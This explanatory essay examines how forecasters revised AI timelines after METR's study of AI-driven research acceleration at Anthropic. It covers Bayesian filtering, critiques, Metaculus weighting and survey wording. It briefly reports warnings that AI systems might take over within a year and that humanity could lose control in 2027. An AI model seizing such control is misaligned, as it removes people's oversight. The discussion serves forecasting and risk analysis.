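On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week study of Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Other well-known forecasters also issued warnings, and by the end of the month critics were arguing that people had revised their forecasts more than the evidence justified.

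### METR's study of Anthropic

A small team worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They did not ask to test its unreleased models.

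The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that progress on the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. At that rate, an index that used to rise by ten points a year would now rise by 19. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

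The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

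Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from models the public cannot use. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi thinks that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

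METR also considered the interviews and other internal evidence in its overall judgement. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The team then estimated how much of this acceleration was due to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. Brinsa reports that one researcher described trying many more ideas because AI had made each one quicker to implement, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

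The staff's ratings of their own productivity are even harder to interpret. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji to report how many times more productive AI made them. The average answer in October was about 12, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result, and the idea being tested may turn out to be useless.

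Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

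Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. According to Zvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result did not simply confirm their expectations. But METR depends on Anthropic for this kind of access, and Anthropic offered one team member a job during the project. The team member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

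Some of November's news had been known inside Anthropic since the summer. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. KSL quotes METR as finding that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in mid-July, although METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project made its August forecasts without the private figures.

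### How the AI Futures Project used the result

Lifland and colleagues first estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would make it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72, times as fast.

Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. They kept only the model's simulated futures that matched 1.7, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

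Discarding the simulations that conflict with the evidence is a way of applying Bayes' rule. Here is an invented set of 10,000 simulated futures.

| AI's speed-up in November 2026 | Futures | Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.7 times | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Less than 1.7 times | 9,600 | 2,400 | 25% |
| **All** | **10,000** | **2,760** | **28%** |

Before the evidence arrives, the forecaster should put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 28%. A forecaster who then learns for certain that the speed-up is at least 1.7 times should consider only the first row and raise the probability to 90%. This revision involves no change to the model, because the evidence only rules out some of the model's possible futures.

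Adding a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May, made the forecast later, even though it means AI was already helping in the spring. Simulations that reach 1.7 in November usually climb more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months. Requiring 1.2 in May removes many of the steepest ones, and in those that remain, the speed-up also grows more slowly after November.

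Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several simpler calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| August model, filtered for a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in software uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
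| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The simpler methods give later dates partly because they leave out the further acceleration that more capable AI would bring. Extending the growth in AI's research taste requires no assumption about this effect, and if that growth continues at its recent pace, AI's research taste reaches the required level in 2027.

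### When the evidence is itself an estimate

METR arrived at a speed-up of 1.7 times by estimating the total acceleration, with a wide range, and then guessing how much of it came from AI. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra speed, its contribution would be 1.24 times for a total of 1.3, or 2.6 times for a total of 3. A filter set at 1.7 excludes both possibilities.

A forecaster can allow for this by averaging the two answers in the invented example. Suppose they are 60% sure, after reading the report, that the speed-up really is at least 1.7 times. They should then give a superhuman AI researcher this chance of arriving by the end of 2027:

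0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 25% = 64%

That is still a large increase from 28%, but it leaves more than a one-in-three chance that 2027 ends without one, compared with one in ten if the estimate were treated as an observation.

METR's reputation alone cannot justify the 60%, because a surprising claim needs stronger evidence than an expected one. Moving from a prior probability of 4% (odds of 1 to 24) to 60% (odds of 3 to 2) takes evidence that is 36 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not. METR's report is probably weaker evidence than that, since METR would not have been surprised by a total of 1.3. If such a report is ten times as likely when the speed-up is real, the forecaster should give the speed-up a probability of about 29%, which puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 44%.

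The counter-argument is that the 4% came from a model that its creators knew could be wrong. Someone who already distrusted the model might have given the speed-up a 15% chance in August. The same report should then raise that to 64%, and put their forecast for the end of 2027 at about 66%. Two people can therefore agree about everything in METR's report and still make forecasts on either side of 50%, because they started from different probabilities in August.

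Another problem is that when fewer than one in 25 simulations match the evidence, those that do may have matched it through an unusual combination of inputs. In the median surviving simulation, AI's research taste in September 2026 already equals that of a median human researcher. This does not fit METR's interviews very well. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

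A later METR study casts more doubt on it. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented tests of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one test, the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, work that METR's own researchers do. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are limited evidence about Anthropic, because its internal models are more capable than the public ones and designing evaluations is only one kind of research. But if AI is speeding up Anthropic's work for some reason other than good research taste, the filtered simulations may have the right speed-up but the wrong date.

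Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their August model but reached no strong conclusion. They had written the post quickly and invited corrections. Rather than simply adopt the filtered result, they forecast a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

### Who else changed their forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the study, read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration." Mother Jones also quotes her as writing that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. "Naively" here means assuming that a trend simply continues, which she may not have thought the most likely outcome.

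Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, warned of a "reasonable chance" that the world was six months from a disaster that would kill very large numbers of people, or from the overthrow of the government. Zvi reports that Christiano also thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. We can't tell from these statements how much his probability estimate had changed.

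Other forecasters had recorded their expectations more clearly. Ryan Greenblatt had thought AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

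Zvi made only minor changes to his forecasts. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought it realistic, although unlikely, that humanity would lose control of its future during 2027.

### Were the revisions overdue?

Zvi argues that many of the forecasters who revised in November should have done so earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its document on Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi asks what people had expected METR to find inside the company, and whether they needed three METR researchers to confirm the speed-up. He also worries that some of them went on to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default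 rather than as one serious possibility.

The AI Futures Project published its forecasts in August, before the Opus 5.5 document came out and while Anthropic's public statements were understating the acceleration. Those forecasts are therefore easier to defend than its failure to revise them in late September. A partial revision then would have made the November revision smaller.

In the forecasters' defence, companies have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its products are improving themselves. An outside group's confirmation should therefore count for more than the company's word, even if the two numbers are similar. But this defence is weaker for any forecaster who already believed the companies, because they learned little from METR.

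### Tadepalli's case that people are updating too quickly

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) withdrew much of his support for the findings of METR's report, which he had largely confirmed in a recent explainer. He became less comfortable with them as he thought them over and saw new evidence.

His first objection is about what happens after AI research is automated. The AI Futures model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI as another stage of the same process. Many people who expect superintelligence much later disagree, because they think AI will still need data from the outside world in fields such as medicine or business, and that faster research inside an AI company cannot supply it. METR's report contains no evidence on that question, so someone who in October expected a long delay at this stage has no reason to expect a shorter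 one now. The objection is a good reason to distrust the 35–65% for TED-AI, but it doesn't affect the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

Tadepalli next questions how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute that companies use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will give them more compute to test their ideas. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli estimates that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate and nothing else changed, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast.

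He also argues that the staff's reports of their own productivity cannot be right. His explainer had used a figure of seven times, well below the 12 times in the Slack polls, and found that this would be enough for AI to speed up overall progress by about 1.6 times. He later calculated that if the figure were seven times, Anthropic would do better to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than to give up its best AI models. His figures fit a rule in which making everyone seven times as fast is equivalent to having 7², or 49, times as many people. A company with AI could then keep one researcher in 49 and still do as much as its full staff would without AI.

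OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. Its update *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Tadepalli calculates that these answers correspond to working about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be only slightly larger.

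The two surveys used different baselines. Anthropic's staff compared their productivity with what it would be without AI, whereas Tadepalli says OpenAI's researchers compared the newest systems with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. The second comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. It may still be more useful for explaining an acceleration that began in late 2025, since researchers were using AI before then.

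Tadepalli's alternative does not fully explain METR's result either. Multiplying his factor of 1.24 for experimental compute by 1.11 for AI's help gives about 1.4, the figure METR found when it included all developers' models. If Anthropic's progress really has doubled, something else must account for the rest of the increase; otherwise, the apparent doubling may partly result from how METR measured it.

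If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI should speed progress up further, but if extra computing power is causing it, progress will slow when the company can no longer increase its spending so quickly. Either way, the faster pace brings a superhuman AI researcher closer for as long as it lasts, so extending the recent trend in a straight line still gives an arrival date of 2027. Tadepalli's argument most weakens the filtered model, which assumes that the speed-up causes further speed-up.

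Tadepalli also cites evidence from Google DeepMind. He and others had stopped counting it among the leading developers, partly because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with research. Then DeepMind released new Gemini models that scored very well on benchmarks. If AI's help with research were decisive, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's internal models may still be weaker, so the releases are evidence against a runaway lead but are less informative about how much AI helps everyone.

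### What AI does at work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam objects that the forecasts depend on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own researchers give it. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The original *AI 2027* scenario projected tasks more than 100 times as long as those in the company data by this point.

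Part of that gap was expected. METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold. Those gaps amount to at most two doublings, or about eight months if task lengths double every four months.

His point about growth is more serious. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. If the real trend is slower, the gap between forecast and actual progress will keep growing, and moving the benchmark forecast back by a fixed number of months won't correct it.

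The choice of an 80% success standard makes a large difference, however. OpenAI's own summary of its data shows much more encouraging progress. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. AI can therefore complete nearly half of the tasks that take a few hours, but it still fails too often on short ones to meet the 80% standard. Success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

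Slow growth in what AI can do alone is also compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic's researchers said AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and an assistant that often fails can still save time if people notice its mistakes quickly. The AI Futures Project had already stopped relying mainly on time horizons in August. Naam's data are a stronger argument against the next step, in which AI does the research without people, because an unattended system needs to be reliable.

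### Independent evidence and shared evidence

By late November, METR, the AI Futures Project, Cotra and many others were all warning of very fast progress. Much of that agreement comes from one report, which Lifland and colleagues called the biggest single influence on their forecasts. Cotra's comments were about the same report. The people involved also know each other well. Mother Jones describes the field as a small world and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married.

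Suppose a reader gives a superhuman AI researcher a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, then sees a report that is three times as likely to appear if one is coming that year as if one isn't. The odds go from 1:3 to 1:1, so the reader should now give it 50%. Three respected forecasters then read the report and announce earlier dates. If they know nothing beyond what is in the report, the reader should stay at 50%. Treating each announcement as fresh evidence of the same strength would wrongly raise the odds to 27:1, or 96%.

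METR's researchers are a partial exception because they saw the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version, so their conclusions reflect information missing from it. A forecaster who has read only the published version can reason well about it but can't add new observations.

The AI Futures Project's methods also overlap. The filtered model and the extension of research taste both use the recent faster pace of progress, and the automation ratings are Anthropic's assessments of its own work. The methods' agreement on 2027 is therefore weaker support than agreement between studies of different companies would be.

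Evidence from other companies points to slower change. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Tadepalli thinks Google's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

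Tadepalli finds people's revisions suspiciously lopsided. When METR's report came out, some people posted that it made them feel physically ill. A forecaster who brought a date forward by two years because one leading company had doubled its pace should move it partway back on learning that another company's pace had barely changed. The move back could reasonably be smaller if the forecaster thinks one company automating its research is enough to bring the date forward for everyone, but it should not be zero.

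McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress. That could fill some gaps left by the redactions, but it would cover the same company's data. A study of OpenAI or Google, with the level of access METR had at Anthropic, would do more to show whether the doubling reflects AI research in general or an unusual year at one company.

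## Why the medians of crowds and surveys move

A single forecaster such as Kokotajlo moves a published date by changing a model, an input or an opinion. A crowd's median date can move without any such change, because different people answered, the organisers gave old answers less weight than new ones, or they reworded the question. Someone who sees only the published date can't tell these causes from a real change of mind.

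### Five fixed opinions and three newcomers

Suppose five forecasters expect AGI in 2029, 2032, 2036, 2041 and 2055. Their median is 2036. Then three more people join, expecting 2028, 2028 and 2030. The two middle answers are now 2030 and 2032, so the median moves five years earlier, to 2031, although none of the original five changed their forecasts.

The median can even move in the opposite direction from every individual revision. If each of the original five had pushed their date back by a year just before the newcomers arrived, the median would still have moved four and a half years earlier, to the middle of 2031.

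One remedy is to follow individuals. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a post on LessWrong, charts people who have published at least two dated forecasts of AGI. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts earlier, and during 2025 most moved them later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The chart is rough, because its author rounded the forecasts to four points in time, guessed how wide some of the ranges were, and accepted fairly different definitions of AGI. It probably also leaves out many people who saw no reason to change, since they are less likely to publish a second forecast.

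### How Metaculus weights its forecasters

Each person who answers a date question on Metaculus enters a probability distribution. According to its published rule, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, orders the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. It then averages the distributions using those weights. The median of that average is the "community prediction".

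In the small example, this rule would give the three newcomers 59% of the total weight, though they are only three of the eight people. If each person's forecast is a single year, the weighted median is 2030 instead of 2031.

The effect is much stronger in a large crowd. With 1,800 forecasters, the most recent 60 or so have half the weight, and the most recent 200 have more than nine-tenths. The date therefore mostly reflects recent answers, even though the displayed number of forecasters includes everyone who has ever answered.

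The rule lets the date respond to news even if hundreds of early participants never come back. The site also gives people an incentive to revisit their forecasts as new information arrives, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Because of the rule, though, it is hard to tell from a change in the date how many people changed their minds.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a community date of April 2030 when 1,499 people had answered it. In August 2025, with 1,741 forecasters, the date was July 2032. At least 242 of the forecasts were therefore new. Any forecast left unrevised since the earlier date was among the oldest 1,499, which together carried less than 5% of the weight under the weighting rule. The two dates therefore summarize nearly separate sets of forecasts. Some people may have contributed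 to both by revising their forecasts, but the published totals don't show how many.

A forecast's weight also depends on the order in which it was submitted, not on its age. If nobody else submits a forecast for six months, a six-month-old forecast loses no weight.

### What would count as "weakly general AI"

Metaculus has asked since January 2020 when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wanted a single system that can do several things a typical college-educated person finds easy:

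- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell a program from a person;
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the questions;
- learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms.

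The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, and a developer can't simply bolt four specialised programs together.

These conditions have little to do with whether AI can take over a programmer's job. A company could build an extremely useful coding agent without ever testing it on Montezuma's Revenge, and a system could meet all four conditions and change very little. Forecasters on other sites have argued for years about how many Metaculus users follow the written criteria and how many forecast whatever "general AI" means to them. If newcomers read the criteria less carefully than longtime users, the forecast date will move as they arrive, even if both groups agree about the technology.

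The question about the first general AI system has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, score highly on questions from many fields and on programming problems, and control a robot body well enough to assemble a complicated model car. A demonstration, a credible statement from the developer, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts can settle the question. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system, even if it is judged to qualify only later.

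That rule about dates may explain why a quarter of the probability in the weak question lay on dates that had already passed. On 26 October 2026, the community date was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the probability ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system would turn out to have met the criteria. Others may have made their forecasts months earlier and not come back to remove the probability on dates that had since passed. The early date is evidence about AI only in the first case.

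### Two Metaculus dates since 2024

The forecast date for the weak question fell sharply in the question's first years, and a headline in The Decoder gave it as 2026. The table shows later dates for both questions and how far away each date was at the time.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | Wait | First general AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 24 months | – | – |
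| July or August 2025 | May 2027 | 22 months | July 2032 | 6.9 years |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
| 26 February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | 7.1 years |
| 15 March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 | 6.2 years |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 | 4.0 years |

In the 19 months from December 2024 to July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 20 months later, and the wait stayed at about two years throughout. A constant yearly chance of arrival would produce the same drift, so the later date may not reflect a steady loss of confidence. However, one might have expected the wait to shrink in a field that was progressing quickly.

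Between July and October 2026, it shrank from 25 months to ten. Over the same three months, the forecast date for the first general AI system moved almost two years earlier. The passage of time cannot explain either change, since it pushes forecast dates later. The displayed number of forecasters hardly changed on either question, but a few dozen new forecasts could have moved both dates a long way. These readings predate METR's report on Anthropic by ten days, so that report did not cause the changes, though Anthropic's own claim of a speed-up was already public.

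A different set of people answered a third Metaculus question, about the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2026 the median answer from these 357 forecasters was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the site's date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's date for the first general AI system. A year earlier, the same sum put superintelligence three years before general AI. Medians do not add exactly, and because these distributions are so lopsided, the true total would probably be later. Even so, no sensible individual would put superintelligence before general AI. The dates come from one crowd of 357 and two of nearly 2,000, who may interpret "general" differently.

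### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts collects all its responses within a few months, so it does not weight them by recency, and its surveys are free of the recency effect. It fits a smooth curve to each researcher's answers, averages the curves and finds the year at which the average reaches 50%. The results still depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

Some respondents get a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others get one about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both versions are about what is feasible, and not about whether employers would actually replace people. In the three editions up to 2023, the dates for a 50% chance were:

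| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would still need a human for another 69 years. The gap is only ten years for the earlier dates in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents in aggregate gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 10% chance that they could do every occupation by 2037.

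Part of the explanation may be what respondents picture. Before giving a date, people who get the occupation version consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. With that job in mind, they will probably give a later date than people who have been thinking about tasks in general.

The form of the question also affects the median. AI Impacts gives some respondents a probability and asks for the year, and gives others a number of years and asks for the probability. The second form tends to produce later dates. A researcher might answer "20 years" when asked when the chance will reach 50%, but "30%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. A survey that changed the mix of the two forms would therefore move its median even if respondents had learned nothing new.

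For this reason, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey with nearly all the questions unchanged. AI Impacts warns against comparing the 2022 results with much of the data from a 2019 survey by another group, which reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence.

Wording therefore can't explain why the "every task" date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions, after hardly moving in the previous six years. A change in who was surveyed might explain some of the shift. The 2022 edition had 738 respondents, who had published at two large machine-learning conferences. The 2023 edition had 2,778 and drew on six venues, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). But Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, and the "every occupation"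 date also moved 48 years earlier. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between the two surveys. A real change of opinion is the most likely explanation for most of the shift, but a survey that draws new people each time cannot show how many individuals changed their minds.

### Asking the same people twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether they changed their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Replacing some members could therefore move the panel's median considerably.

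People also skip rounds. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 335 people, made up of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The Institute repeated a first-round question in the eighth round, nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Comparing only those 264 people's answers from the two rounds removes the effect of newcomers and dropouts.

The repeated question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The rise of humans is at level 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level:

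| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The modest rise in the average therefore hides a good deal of movement in both directions, which surveying different people each time could not have shown. The comparison leaves out people who stopped answering, and nobody knows whether their views changed in the same way.

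The panel's date for AGI is less useful for studying revisions, because the Institute first asked for it in April 2026. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and the median superforecaster said 2047. These are dates for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming that happens before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall chance is about 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 50%) and about 60% by 2065, and their unconditional median falls somewhere in the late 2050s. Comparing a conditional median from one year with an unconditional median from another could therefore show a shift of seven or eight years even if the forecasts hadn't changed.

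The Institute's definition is also demanding. The system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and at no more than five times the cost of a human. Metaculus does not require that breadth, but it does require a robot. In July 2026, its forecast date was 18 years earlier than the experts' date, and it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from who was answering.

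Even a careful panel's median can change because a question is reworded, without any change in the panellists' beliefs. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an earlier result that the panel's report presented as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panellists had in fact estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress when 2030 came. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid, should have answered 25%. Another who saw a 25% chance of rapid progress, and expected the panel to be unanimous either way, might also have answered 25%. If a later round asked directly for the probability of rapid progress, the first would answer 0% and the second 25%.

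### Opposite directions in early 2026

In the first half of 2026, the AI Futures Project and Metaculus seemed to disagree about whether the evidence supported earlier or later dates. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, but the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved ten months later between October 2025 and July 2026. Metaculus users had access to nearly all the evidence that had impressed the modellers, including METR's new results and the growing popularity of coding agents.

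The Metaculus date for the first general AI system moved eight months earlier over the same period, in the same direction as the forecasts of the modellers and of everyone who revised in the LessWrong chart. This removes most of the contradiction, since only the date for weakly general AI moved later, and that question differs from the Automated Coder milestone in ways that matter for this comparison.

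The evidence of early 2026 was mostly about programming. In the AI Futures model, a faster trend in METR's programming tasks almost automatically moves the forecast for the Automated Coder earlier. It has much less effect on the weak question, which depends on a chat with suspicious judges and an old video game, especially if no developer has a reason to run those tests. The weak question's forecast was also more sensitive to delay because the expected wait was short. Nine months without a qualifying announcement used up a large part of the period in which forecasters had expected one, but nine months is a small fraction of a seven-year wait.

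New forecasters may also have contributed to the later date. The displayed number of forecasters on the weak question rose from about 1,700 to about 1,800 between the two readings. A hundred new forecasts would hold roughly 70% of the weight if nobody else revised, so the change may be due as much to who joined as to what anyone learned. The AI Futures Project does not have this problem, because the same few people publish each update and list their reasons.

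Moving in opposite directions also brought the two forecasts closer together. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was August 2028, and Kokotajlo's latest median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028. The agreement was partly a coincidence, since the two milestones are so different. By the end of October, the Metaculus forecast had moved to September 2027, and Kokotajlo's median from August was November 2027.

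## What the size and frequency of revisions say about accuracy

Researchers can compare the size and frequency of forecast revisions with accuracy only on questions that already have answers, so most of the evidence comes from questions about politics and world events that stayed open for a few months. On those questions, people who made small, frequent revisions were more accurate than people who made large, rare ones. Much of their advantage came from better initial estimates.

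### Scoring a forecast that changes

A Brier score applies to a single probability. To score a changing forecast, tournament organisers usually calculate the Brier score of the forecaster's latest probability each day and average these scores over the life of the question. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, does much the same with a series of checkpoints.

Consider one forecaster who stays at 30% and another who alternates daily between 10% and 50%. Both average 30%.

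| | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Alternating between 10% and 50% | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The alternating forecaster scores 0.04 worse either way. For any series of forecasts on one question:

average score = (average forecast − outcome)² + variance of the forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Here every forecast is 20 points from 30%, so the variance is 0.2², or 0.04. The rule follows from expanding the score. A forecast equal to the average m plus a deviation d scores (m − o)² + 2d(m − o) + d², where o is the outcome. The deviations average zero, so the middle term disappears when the scores are averaged, leaving the steady forecaster's score, (m − o)², plus the variance.

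If events like this one happen 30% of the time, the steady forecaster will score 0.21 on average and the alternating one 0.25. Someone who always says 50% also scores 0.25, so the swings leave the alternating forecaster no more accurate than that.

Revisions of the same size can also improve the score. A forecaster might start at 30% and learn something on the first day that is equally likely to justify a move to 10% or to 50%. If events then happen as often as forecast, the average score is 0.17, which is 0.04 better than staying at 30%.

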